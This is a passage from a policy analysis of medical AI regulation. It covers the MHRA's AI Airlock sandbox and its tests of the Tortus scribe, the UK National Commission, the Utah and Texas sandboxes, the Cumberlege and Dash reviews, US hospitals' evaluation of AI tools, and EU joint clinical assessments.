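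Only three of the seven phase 2 products went through workshops, virtual tests and real-world tests. The other four had only workshops, so their case studies are closer to expert discussion than to experiment.

Finally, each company writes up its findings, and the MHRA compares them with one another and with the workshop discussions. Phase 2 ended with 31 recommendations for the MHRA, manufacturers and others.

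Two groups supervise the programme. The Airlock Committee of Experts advises on the tests. Its members come from the NHS, NICE, universities, the regulators of research, personal data and care quality, and the approved bodies, which certify higher-risk devices in Great Britain. A Governance Board led by clinicians approves the choice of companies and oversees the work. It includes officials, academics and industry representatives.

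Neither group lists patients in its published membership, although patient and public representatives attended the phase 2 workshops. They could comment there on particular products, but apparently had no say in which products the MHRA chose or what it recommended. Industry had a place on the board, and under Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism patients would have had one too.

### When a note-taking tool becomes a medical device

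Tortus, one of the phase 2 products, shows what the Airlock can find out. It transcribes a consultation and uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write a clinical note or referral letter. The doctor must check the result before saving it. Such tools, known as AI scribes, have spread quickly through the NHS.

In UK law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The company behind Tortus describes its product as administrative support, but had registered it as a Class I device, the lowest-risk category. Companies certify most Class I devices themselves, without an approved body checking them.

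An AI scribe that uses a language model can influence treatment even if its maker did not intend it to. If it adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, the next doctor to read the note may act on it. In one test, the software wrote that a patient had never been exposed to asbestos at work, although nobody had said so. This could lead a doctor to overlook an occupational lung disease.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes the company's account of how it measured the problem. Software split each note into short pieces and compared them with the transcript. When the transcript did not support a piece, a second language model assessed whether that piece could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. If the model flagged even one piece as able to do so, the whole note counted as outside the product's purpose.

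The company tested two safeguards. The Shell checks the draft against the transcript and removes or corrects unsupported content. The Context Guardrail blocks typed instructions that go beyond note-taking, such as a request for a treatment plan. The table shows the share of notes with out-of-scope content.

| Safeguards in use | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
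| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

In the simulations, the company added a problematic instruction to every consultation, and both safeguards helped. Doctors rarely type such instructions, so in the 580 real consultations only one of the safeguards, the Shell, had a statistically clear effect. A company that had tested its product only on simulated misuse would have overestimated how well one of its main safeguards works in practice.

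The 20% figure can be consistent with another of the company's results, that the transcript or the doctor's typed comments supported 98.9% of the content of real notes when the Shell was on. If a note has 20 statements and each has a 1.1% chance of being unsupported, about 20% of notes will contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.989²⁰). A doctor who has read several faultless notes may stop looking for errors in the next one. Workshop participants expected this, and the MHRA concluded that companies should not treat human checking as a fixed safeguard.

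The results are limited because the company tested its own product and an AI model decided which errors mattered. In another phase 2 project, on hospital discharge summaries, the MHRA found that an AI judge was not sufficient on its own. The tests also did not measure how many errors doctors caught or whether any patient came to harm. Some of the experts pointed out that doctors cannot guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own notes either, so a fair test would compare the product's notes with doctors' notes.

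The company concluded that a maker's stated intention may not be enough to classify this kind of software, but the MHRA kept the intention test. Its guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), gives nine examples. A scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest billing-style codes for conditions that the doctor has named, and a doctor reviews the result. It becomes one if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself. It also becomes one if the maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", even if it works the same way as a scribe that is not a device, and a disclaimer does not cancel such a claim. A scribe does not become a device because it accidentally makes things up, though the MHRA expects makers to design their products to prevent this.

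Based on these examples, Tortus as its maker describes it would probably not count as a device. *Ambient voice technology regulation*, from the trade body techUK, welcomed the clarity of the guidance. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the guidance dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who thought it left doctors to judge the accuracy of products without being trained to do so.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* sets out the fullest criticism. The college thinks paperwork is hard to separate from decision support, because a scribe selects what is important enough to include in a summary that doctors then use to make decisions. It also notes that the NHS previously listed suppliers only if their scribes had Class I registration. If a scribe that is not classed as a device makes a harmful mistake, the college expects individual doctors and hospitals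 to bear more of the blame.

Class I registration offered limited protection, since no outside body checked the product before sale. But it brought a legal duty to monitor the product in use, and the Tortus results suggest that monitoring is what scribes most need. The MHRA could have kept that duty for all scribes without applying the rest of device regulation, although this would probably have needed a change in the law.

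### Did the Airlock change anything?

The MHRA hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate phase 2. Woodnewton interviewed participants, observed some activities, surveyed a wider group and reviewed the programme's documents. People were very satisfied with how the MHRA ran the sandbox and valued the chance to speak openly with a regulator.

Some participants found the workshops too theoretical, or thought that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them. Technical experts wanted six to 12 months for testing, but the whole engagement with companies had lasted about six months. Participants also asked for less paperwork, clearer terminology and more involvement of patients and clinicians. Their most consistent complaint was that the programme's insights had not yet become guidance or policy. The MHRA quotes one participant who thought the programme would prove its worth only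 when its lessons shaped the rules.

This evidence concerns how the programme ran, and it is not very precise. The MHRA's summary of the evaluation reports strong satisfaction but not how many people replied or what share were satisfied. The participating companies also had good reason to view the programme favourably, since they had won its seven places from a field of 51 applications.

The evidence that the AI Airlock influenced decisions is weaker. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* records a workshop on Tortus and a weight-loss app, and the scribe guidance appeared less than six months later. The guidance follows some of the phase 2 recommendations, such as giving worked examples and not relying on disclaimers. But scribes were already in wide use, so the MHRA would probably have had to clarify their status anyway.

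Companies in phase 2 also said that the UK's lack of formal rules on predetermined change control plans, which set out future software updates in advance, was a serious barrier. Draft regulations that would introduce such rules appeared while the MHRA was writing its report. However, the MHRA had already published principles for these plans, so the Airlock may have improved the details of the regulations without prompting them. The draft regulations would not apply to Class I devices.

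The Airlock cannot produce evidence about patient outcomes as long as its tests keep the software out of patients' care. This protects patients, but the MHRA learns how often a scribe makes an error without learning how such errors would affect them.

The government has decided to continue the AI Airlock, and Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026) reports funding of £1.2 million a year until 2029. In the third phase, the MHRA plans to run longer tests and link each output to a specific MHRA action. Those links would address the main complaint and make the Airlock's influence much easier to check.

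### How the National Commission gathered views

The Airlock heard mostly from experts and companies, while the National Commission tried to hear from everyone else too. The Commission's deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is England's Patient Safety Commissioner, whose job is to speak up for patients. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that more than 12,000 people gave evidence.

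Most participants probably answered a poll, since the other groups add up to fewer than 1,500 people. The call for evidence, an online questionnaire open to anyone from December 2025 to February 2026, received 761 responses. Another 117 people from 31 professional and health care organisations joined discussion groups, 363 attended a public online meeting, and 78 members of the public took part in longer workshops. The charity National Voices also held workshops with 26 people from groups that consultations often miss: young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability.

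In the call for evidence, 77% of the patients and members of the public who responded thought the current rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Health professionals were divided, with 52% on the loose side and 37% on the restrictive side. People chose whether to respond, so these figures do not represent the whole population, but they show how large a disagreement the Commission had to resolve.

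The Health Foundation, an independent charity, and the polling company Ipsos brought together 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in March and April 2026. Over three workshops, participants heard from experts, considered examples of medical AI and discussed which trade-offs they would accept. Accuracy was their top priority. They also thought that human oversight was essential, that regulation should be proportionate to risk, and that AI should not make care worse for any group. Workshops give people time to understand a subject before they judge it, which a poll cannot do, but 78 people are too few to measure how common a view is.

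### From public priorities to recommendations

In September 2026 the Commission recommended monitoring AI devices throughout their working lives, with more regular reports on their performance. Of its recommendations, this one most clearly matches what people asked for. Participants in the Health Foundation's workshops did not want regulators to rely only on a check before sale. HTN reports that in the call for evidence, 65% thought more should be done on post-market surveillance.

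But this agreement does not show that the public influenced the recommendation. The *Summary minutes* of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare show that commissioners had already discussed monitoring after sale on 15 December 2025, four days before the call for evidence opened. The Airlock pilot had also supported such monitoring. The public may have made the recommendation easier to defend, but the idea did not come from them.

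The link is looser for staged authorisation. Under this proposal, the MHRA would give a new AI model something like a learner driver's licence. Hospitals that could show they were ready for AI would use the model under close supervision, and the MHRA would authorise it more fully only after it had performed well. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that commissioners were considering papers on both parts of this proposal on 20 March 2026, before the public workshops had finished.

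Staged authorisation fits the public's wish for scrutiny in proportion to risk. But it would let hospitals use some products before the evidence was complete, and the people in National Voices' workshops wanted rigorous checks before use and put safety ahead of speed. The proposal responds at least as much to industry's complaint about restrictive rules as to the public's wishes. It could still be safer than the present system if the supervision is real, because many products now reach patients with little checking before or after sale.

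The public is more likely to have influenced the recommendations on openness. People repeatedly asked to know when AI was being used in their care. The Commission recommended a proportionate way of telling them, and a public source of safety information about individual devices, including reported incidents. Some participants had asked for more, including a way to opt out and speak to a person. The MHRA's summary of the recommendations does not mention a right to opt out.

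The Commission also recommended giving the MHRA greater powers, including the power to impose fines. It called for contracts that divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the hospital, so that front-line staff do not bear the whole burden once a product is in use. This concern is similar to the Royal College of Physicians' objection to the scribe guidance, which the MHRA had published six weeks earlier.

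### The response to the Commission

When it published its report, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) said that a response from across government would follow. On 6 October 2026, the MHRA launched the third phase of the Airlock, which focuses on post-market surveillance and oversight throughout a device's life (MHRA, *AI Airlock*). This focus is modest evidence that the Commission influenced decisions, since it follows one of the Commission's main recommendations. New duties for companies and new powers for the MHRA would be much stronger evidence, but some of these need legislation.

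Most organisations that commented on the day of publication were positive. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from the safety investigators at HSSIB, welcomed the emphasis on shared responsibility and on how people use technology in practice. The Health Foundation's chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, was more cautious and thought the real test would be whether the NHS had the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale. Her concern is a serious one for both main recommendations. Staged authorisation needs hospitals that can supervise a new product closely, which are likely to be large and well funded. Patients elsewhere would get new products later, and the evidence would come from places where AI is most likely to work well.

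### US state sandboxes

The Airlock leaves the law as it is and keeps its tests away from patients' care. Utah takes the opposite approach. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, opened in 2024, can sign a "regulatory mitigation" agreement with a company. The state relaxes particular rules, initially for up to a year, and in return the company accepts safeguards and shares data.

One of the first agreements was with ElizaChat, which wanted to offer teenagers mental health support through a chatbot. The company risked breaking the rules against practising therapy without a licence, so the state agreed to give it time to correct any violation before imposing a penalty. The office also studied mental health chatbots more widely, and its study directly informed a 2025 Utah law that requires such chatbots to tell users they are not human, restricts advertising in them and limits the sale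 of users' information. This is stronger evidence of influence on decisions than the Airlock can yet offer, although legislators in other states were also worried about chatbots and acted without a sandbox.

A second agreement goes much further. Politico reported in January 2026 that Utah had allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The programme covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excludes painkillers that people may misuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's review. The company took out malpractice insurance for the system.

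There is a good case for the experiment. People often stop taking medicines for high blood pressure or depression because a prescription runs out, and a renewal usually requires little judgement. Occasionally it requires more, for example when a patient has developed kidney disease or started a drug that interacts with the first. The American Medical Association warned of serious risks if doctors had no part in such decisions.

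Doctronic supported its application with a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases, in which it said the AI's treatment plan matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. That means four disagreements, and with a sample this small, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a long-term prescription. The review of 250 renewals is more relevant, but that sample is also small. Even if doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 mistakes per 10,000 renewals. Continuing to check a random sample after the first 250 would reduce this uncertainty at little cost.

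Utah said it would look at how promptly patients received their medicines and whether they kept taking them, as well as safety, satisfaction and cost. Some of these are outcome measures, which the Airlock lacks. To interpret them, the state would need a comparison group, such as similar patients who renew their prescriptions through a clinic, because people who choose an AI service may be younger, healthier or more organised than those who don't.

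Texas created a broader sandbox in a 2025 law, covering AI in any industry. Participants can test their systems for up to three years, and the state does not punish them during that time for breaking the rules it has waived. Companies must report every three months on their systems' performance, their efforts to reduce risks, and feedback from users and others.

Both programmes are mainly agreements between a company and state officials. They become joint oversight only when a hospital, university, professional society or patient group also helps to design the test or judge the results. State officials often know less about medicine than the company does, so lacking such a partner matters more here than in the Airlock, which has a large committee of experts. States also cannot waive federal law, so the FDA could still decide that prescription-renewal software is a medical device and needs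 its permission.

### Independent verification

State legislators have also considered licensing private bodies to do the checking. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate organisations to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection if an injured person sued them. The bill, which was not specific to health care, stalled in committee that year. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted the same idea in other states, calling the bodies independent verification organisations.

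These bodies would resemble CHAI's assurance laboratories, but a public authority would license them and could withdraw the licence, which answers the complaint that CHAI was accountable to nobody. Legal protection would also give developers a reason to pay for a test, which they never had with CHAI's laboratories.

The same protection creates a new risk. If a developer can choose among several verifiers and gains a legal defence from any of them, it will prefer the one most likely to approve its product. Patients would also find it harder to win compensation if the verifier made a mistake. Before offering any protection, a state could test how serious this risk is by sending every verifier the same product with known faults and publishing how many each one found.

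## Divided institutions and attempts to join them up

Private verifiers would join dozens of bodies that already judge health technology. What one body learns often does not reach the others. Institutional fragmentation is the division of responsibility for one technology among bodies that do not share data, duties or decisions. Governments have tried to fix this by merging some bodies and making others work together.

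### Where responsibility divides

When regulators divide responsibility for a technology, they may leave part of it unchecked. Many American hospitals use software that searches patients' records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, provided a sepsis alert to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. Another federal office certified record systems, but it checked things such as whether they could exchange data. Neither body had to check whether the alert detected sepsis.

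Another gap lies between approval and payment. A regulator can approve a drug after a trial against a placebo, but a payer wants to know whether it is better than the treatment patients already get. If nobody asks for that comparison before the trial starts, it may never be made. Desmet and colleagues also report that confidentiality rules limit what regulators can share with HTA bodies, and that differing conflict-of-interest rules make it hard for both to use the same experts. The drug industry's European federation reported in 2025 that new medicines took an average of 578 days to reach patients after EU approval, with national averages from 128 days in Germany to 840 in Portugal.

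Levels of government can also reach different conclusions about the same product. The MHRA regulates devices for the whole UK, but each nation runs its own health service. In June 2014 Scotland's health secretary asked hospitals there to suspend operations that used pelvic mesh, a plastic net that supports the bladder or other organs. England did not pause most of these operations until July 2018, four years later. It had no duty to act on Scotland's concerns or to explain why it disagreed.

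Poor hospitals are less able than rich ones to test the AI tools they use. A teaching hospital can give this job to its data scientists, but a rural hospital may have nobody to do it, so faults can go unnoticed in the hospitals least able to cope with them.

### Three products and the Cumberlege review

In February 2018 the UK government announced a review of how England's health system had responded to reports of harm from three products: pelvic mesh; sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm unborn children; and hormone pregnancy tests such as Primodos, pills women took until the late 1970s. Baroness Julia Cumberlege and two colleagues met more than 700 people, mostly women. In the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review's *First Do No Harm* (2020), Cumberlege called the system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive".

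Mesh is the clearest case of lost information. Surgeons knew how the operation had gone, family doctors saw women who came back in pain, and the MHRA knew of the problems reported to it, but nobody followed all the women. Cumberlege's panel could not find out how many had received mesh, or how many it had cured or injured. The NHS tried to estimate the numbers from hospital records in 2018, but critics pointed out that the estimate left out private operations and probably understated long-term complications.

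The specialist surgeons' society had its own database. MPs debated a motion that noted a "significant discrepancy" between complication rates in this database and in hospital statistics (Hansard, *Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review*, 2021). One likely reason is that an injured woman may go to a different hospital, whose staff do not report back to the original surgeon. A registry that tracked patients between hospitals, as Australia's joint registry does, could have recorded many of these cases.

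About 10% of children exposed to valproate in the womb have physical birth defects, and about 40% have developmental delay or autism. Doctors had known for years that the drug was dangerous in pregnancy, but too often nobody made sure that the woman taking it knew. The regulator approved the warnings and the manufacturer printed them. A specialist usually started the treatment, a family doctor renewed it, and a pharmacist handed it over, sometimes in a plain box without the printed warning. Each could assume that another had explained the risk.

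Even at these rates, a doctor might not notice a pattern. A doctor who had seen five exposed pregnancies would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of having seen no physical birth defects. Developmental problems appear years later, when the child's teacher or paediatrician may not know what the mother took.

Fragmentation explains less of the delay in warning doctors about Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test. In 1967 the researcher Isabel Gal reported that mothers of children with spina bifida were more likely than other mothers to have taken a hormone pregnancy test. Her study was public, yet British regulators did not warn doctors until 1975. The delay had more to do with how officials weighed the evidence than with who had access to it. Whether Primodos caused birth defects is still disputed. An expert group that advised the MHRA concluded in 2017 that the evidence did not support a causal link.

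Cumberlege's panel accepted that the parts of the system mostly did what they were asked to do. But better links between them would not have been enough, because many women said that doctors had dismissed their symptoms, and a shared database would not include pain that a doctor decided was not worth recording.

The review changed several decisions. England paused mesh operations when the review, still under way, recommended it. A 2021 law created a Patient Safety Commissioner. Cumberlege wanted the commissioner to sit outside the health system and answer to Parliament. The UK's *Government response to the report of the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices* covers reforms to the MHRA and a valproate registry. The registry links prescriptions to maternity records, so it can identify women who take the drug while pregnant. It could also show whether fewer pregnancies are exposed to the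 drug, which would be evidence about outcomes.

### The Dash review and the case for fewer bodies

Five years later, another review concluded that England had too many patient safety bodies. Penny Dash, a physician who chairs NHS England, examined six of them for the government. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025) counts about 40 organisations with a formal role in the quality of care and more than 20 places where patients can give feedback or complain. Over 30 years, 30 inquiries had made more than 1,400 recommendations on the matters that one current inquiry was studying. Most recommendations to the NHS did not include estimates of their costs and benefits.

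Having too many bodies, as Dash feared, can create the gaps that Cumberlege described. A woman injured by an implant might complain to her hospital, the care inspectors, a local patient group or the Patient Safety Commissioner. Only the MHRA can restrict the device, so the complaint may achieve little unless someone passes it on to the MHRA. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints that the NHS has not resolved, warned that concerns could "fall between the cracks" for this reason.

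Dash recommended moving HSSIB, which investigates safety incidents, into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and other providers. The Patient Safety Commissioner would move to the MHRA and concentrate on medicines and devices. Healthwatch, a network that gathers patients' views in every part of England, would close. Regional NHS bodies and local councils would take over its local work, and the health department would take over its national work. The office that supports staff who speak up about poor care would also close.

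The mergers would save little money directly. The newer safety bodies cost at least £60 million a year, about 2% of the £2.8 billion that the NHS paid for clinical negligence in 2023 to 2024. Dash's stronger argument is that inspections, reports and paperwork take staff away from patients. That seems plausible, but the review did not measure how much staff time the mergers would save. It also found that safety had improved only a little as the number of bodies grew, but safety might have become worse without them.

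The loss of independence is easier to see. Cumberlege wanted a commissioner who could criticise the MHRA, but Dash would place that commissioner inside it. The move could give the commissioner quicker access to the MHRA's reports of harm, but it would be safer if the commissioner kept a separate budget and the right to publish without the MHRA's approval. Similarly, regional NHS bodies would gather complaints about services they plan and pay for. The CQC has its own problems. In the UK Parliament's *Report on patient safety across the Health and Care landscape in England* (2025), the health secretary said an earlier review by Dash had shown how it "had been letting people down".

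The Pharmaceutical Journal's *The Dash review and its impact on the future of patient advocacy* reports concerns that the reforms could make the system more complicated. NHS leaders asked the government to give Healthwatch's replacements enough money and support, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Patient safety review now published*. Parliament created Healthwatch by law, so closing it requires a new law. In a note to a parliamentary bill committee on 1 July, Dash (2026) defended the reforms and argued they would give staff more time to care for patients.

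### Who governs medical AI in the United States

American oversight of medical AI depends on what a product does, who uses it and what its maker claims. A 2016 law removed some software from the FDA's control, including many administrative programs and some tools that give doctors advice whose reasons they can check. The FDA expects to regulate fewer of these tools under guidance it issued in January 2026. The table shows the main divisions.

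| Product | Federal oversight | State oversight | What can go unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that reads scans | FDA | Licensing of radiologists, injury claims | Accuracy at each hospital after purchase |
| Risk score in a patient's record | Federal health technology office, or FDA if it is a device | Injury claims | Accuracy on local patients |
| AI scribe | Privacy rules, usually no FDA review | Licensing of doctors, injury claims | Errors that doctors overlook |
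| Software that helps insurers refuse care | CMS, for Medicare plans | Insurance regulators | Wrong refusals that nobody appeals |
| Health chatbot for the public | Federal Trade Commission, or FDA if it is a device | Consumer law, rules on therapy | Harm that no clinician sees |

HHS's health technology office tried to fill one of these gaps. Its rules required makers of certified record systems to tell hospitals how they had developed and tested their predictive tools (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*). In December 2025 the office proposed to remove much of this requirement. That month HHS also asked how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care, and the Federation of American Hospitals (2026) was among those that responded. Hospitals may therefore adopt more tools while receiving less information about them.

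States fill some of the gaps differently. California does not let health insurers rely on AI alone to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, while Utah allows mental health chatbots under a law from the same year. State laws can be useful experiments, but a company may have to change its product from state to state, and a patient may not know which protections apply. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order did not itself repeal any.

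The division could shift again as chatbots take on more of doctors' work. At its 2024 workshop, Stanford HAI asked participants whether to govern AI for patients more like a device or more like a medical professional, and 56% chose the professional. The choice affects who regulates the software, because the FDA approves devices and states license doctors. A licence would suit software that handles many kinds of problem, but state medical boards are used to questioning a person about a mistake and have little experience of testing a program used by a million patients.

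### Which hospitals check their AI tools

Much of the checking falls to hospitals, but not all of them do it. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked their accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*.

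Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to check their models if they had high profit margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger hospital system. Nong and colleagues suggest that other hospitals may lack money or technical skills, underestimate the possible harm, or think that nobody requires them to check.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues followed the same survey for another year in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). The table covers hospitals that used predictive tools and shows the share that checked most or all of them. Critical access hospitals are small and usually remote.

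| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring after introduction, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Hospitals in systems got better at checking their AI tools, while independent hospitals did not. However, independent hospitals used predictive AI much less, at 37% compared with 86% of those in systems. Multiplying these rates by the share of users that did not report checking most of their tools gives a similar result for both groups in 2024, about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all hospitals in systems. The danger is that independent hospitals will adopt more tools without getting better at checking them.

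*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, mostly to write clinical notes. After adjustment for other differences, critical access hospitals were eight percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI but about as likely to use generative AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that, in a 2024 survey, 28% of the hospitals that did not consistently check their predictive models in any of three ways already had generative AI in their record systems.

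These surveys measure whether hospitals say they check, not how well they do it. Only about half of hospitals replied in 2024, and 15% of those using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had checked its accuracy. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% to 17% in a year, and such hospitals will struggle to report faults in those models.

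Batchelder and Dale (2026) describe an AI committee at North Country Hospital, a critical access hospital in Vermont, created to make the adoption of AI safer and more transparent. Small hospitals could pool their results or borrow experts from a university to give such committees enough data and expertise. Record system companies could also supply testing software. Among hospitals that used the market leader's system, 80% checked most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals. Someone independent would need to check the tests, because the company that supplies the software often sells the model too.

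### What held back EUnetHTA

Europe's most ambitious attempt to join up divided institutions concerns the gap between approving medicines and paying for them. The EU approves many medicines for all its members at once, but each country then decides whether to pay for them. National HTA bodies therefore spent years reviewing the same trials separately. In 2006 they began to share the work through a voluntary network called EUnetHTA.

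Zimmermann, Michelmore and Hiligsmann (2023), in *Stakeholder perspectives on cooperation in the clinical and nonclinical health technology assessment*, interviewed 18 people, mostly HTA staff and academics, about the network. The interviewees thought that its reports were high quality and that it had built a shared understanding of what evidence HTA bodies need. Yet on average they rated the results of its last phase, from 2016 to 2021, as neither good nor bad.

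The network's main weakness was its lack of legal authority. It had to ask companies to take part, and some refused. One HTA official said the EMA's information about forthcoming drugs did not arrive in time for planning. Some reports also came too late to save work for countries that had to decide within a fixed period after approval, because their national bodies had already done their own assessments.

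Other difficulties were scientific. Countries use different standard treatments, so a comparison that was useful in Sweden might not be useful in Germany. They also disagreed about which outcomes mattered and whether to accept evidence from non-randomised studies. A patient representative could not tell what effect patients' comments had on the reports. All the HTA officials interviewed came from northern Europe, so the study may have missed problems in countries with smaller agencies and budgets.

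### The EU's joint clinical assessments

An EU law adopted in 2021 replaced this voluntary system with compulsory joint clinical assessments. They began on 12 January 2025 with new cancer drugs and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies. Drugs for rare diseases will follow in 2028 and all other new medicines that the EU approves centrally in 2030. Some high-risk devices are included from 2026, but most medical AI is not. An assessment has six main steps:

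1. The company applies to the EMA for approval and sends information about the drug to the European Commission's HTA secretariat.
2. National HTA bodies appoint an assessor and a co-assessor from different countries.
3. The assessors ask every country which patients, existing treatments and outcomes it wants the report to cover, and combine the answers.
4. The company normally has 100 days to submit the evidence, or 60 if the EMA is reviewing the drug faster than usual.
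5. The assessors write a draft. Patients and clinicians can comment, and the company can point out factual errors.
6. The national bodies endorse the report within 30 days of the drug's approval.

The law deals with two of EUnetHTA's problems by requiring companies to take part and setting a deadline for reports. It does not make countries agree on the right comparison. If they ask about four groups of patients and three existing treatments, the company must provide 12 comparisons. If each covers five outcomes, the report will contain 60 results. Even if the drug were no better or worse than the alternatives, about three results would be statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Countries could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which few results matter most.

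Companies can also ask for a joint scientific consultation before they start a trial, in which HTA bodies advise on the trial's design, alongside the EMA if the company wishes. This consultation might do more to close the gap than the assessment itself, because no report can supply a comparison that the trial never made. But companies told Desmet and colleagues that too few places were available.

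Patients take part in two ways. Individual patients and doctors with relevant experience can advise on a particular drug if they declare their interests and keep the information confidential. A network of patient, professional and industry organisations advises on the system as a whole. In a survey that Desmet and colleagues discuss, groups such as patients and clinicians thought they had very little involvement in HTA, while HTA bodies, payers and policymakers thought these groups had a lot. Patients' representatives wanted training, a committee on patient involvement and a dedicated unit at the European Commission.

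Each country still decides how valuable a drug is, what price to offer and whether to pay for it. The joint report describes how the drug compares with other treatments and how certain the evidence is, but it may not include a ranking of drugs or a judgement on whether the benefit is worth paying for. Countries must consider the report when they decide, and may not ask the company for the same data again. Some neighbours choose to cooperate further. Finland, Norway and Sweden, for example, have analysed costs together to prepare for joint price negotiations.

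The national bodies planned 25 joint assessments for 2025, covering 17 cancer drugs and eight advanced therapies. Few could finish before 2026, because the reports follow EU approval, which usually takes about a year. Completed reports will show that the process works, but the system's effect depends on how countries use them. The law requires countries to explain this for each report, which should provide good evidence about their decisions. Patients may see less of a change, because if a country takes two years to agree on a price, a faster clinical report will shorten only part of the wait.

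### When a second check catches an error

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis alert, using records of 38,455 hospital stays. The alert missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it flagged 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Epic disputed the analysis, but the following year it released a new version of the alert and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data.

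Germany's HTA institute, IQWiG, did something similar for the antidepressant reboxetine, which several European countries had approved in the 1990s. IQWiG refused to judge the drug until its maker, Pfizer, handed over unpublished trials. The full data covered 4,098 patients, 74% of whom had been in trials whose results Pfizer had not published. Reboxetine was no better than a placebo by the main measures and worse than common alternatives. German public insurers stopped paying for it in most cases. The MHRA reviewed the drug in 2011 and still thought its benefits outweighed its risks for severe depression. The two bodies had different questions to answer, and a merged body might never have asked the one IQWiG did.

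Both checks worked because the second body obtained data that earlier users of the evidence lacked. Having several reviewers inside one hospital does not guarantee new data. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one person or group responsible for evaluating it. They compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors all check financial models. But a hospital's AI committee, IT staff and department heads may all read the same sales document. Because they share responsibility, each may also leave the work to the others.

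Trowman and colleagues distinguish repeating work from replicating it in a new setting, where it may teach something new. Five national agencies that read the same cancer trial in the same way are repeating work, and the EU is right to combine their work. But one assessor's mistake could then affect all 27 countries. The law allows countries to add their own analyses, but small countries that joined the system to save effort are unlikely to do many. The EU could pay a separate team to redo a few assessments each year from the original data and publish any differences.

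## Individualist political cultures

The EU's members agreed to compare new medicines together, but the United States has repeatedly closed or restricted public bodies that did similar work. A common explanation is that the United States has an individualist political culture, in which people prize personal choice and distrust collective or state authority. On this account, joint oversight is harder to build and keep where more people hold these views. The explanation is useful only if it accounts for something that a country's constitution, its health care funding and the power of its drug and device makers do not.

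### Theories of regulatory style

Sheila Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares how the United States, Britain and Germany made decisions about biotechnology. She found that each country tests the knowledge behind public decisions in its own way. Americans expect rival experts to attack each other's evidence in public, and they put more trust in numbers than in people. The British rely on individuals with a record of public service, and Germans rely on committees that represent every relevant viewpoint. If she is right, a panel of doctors, patients and officials would have more authority in Germany than in the United States, where the losing side would turn to its own experts and lawyers.

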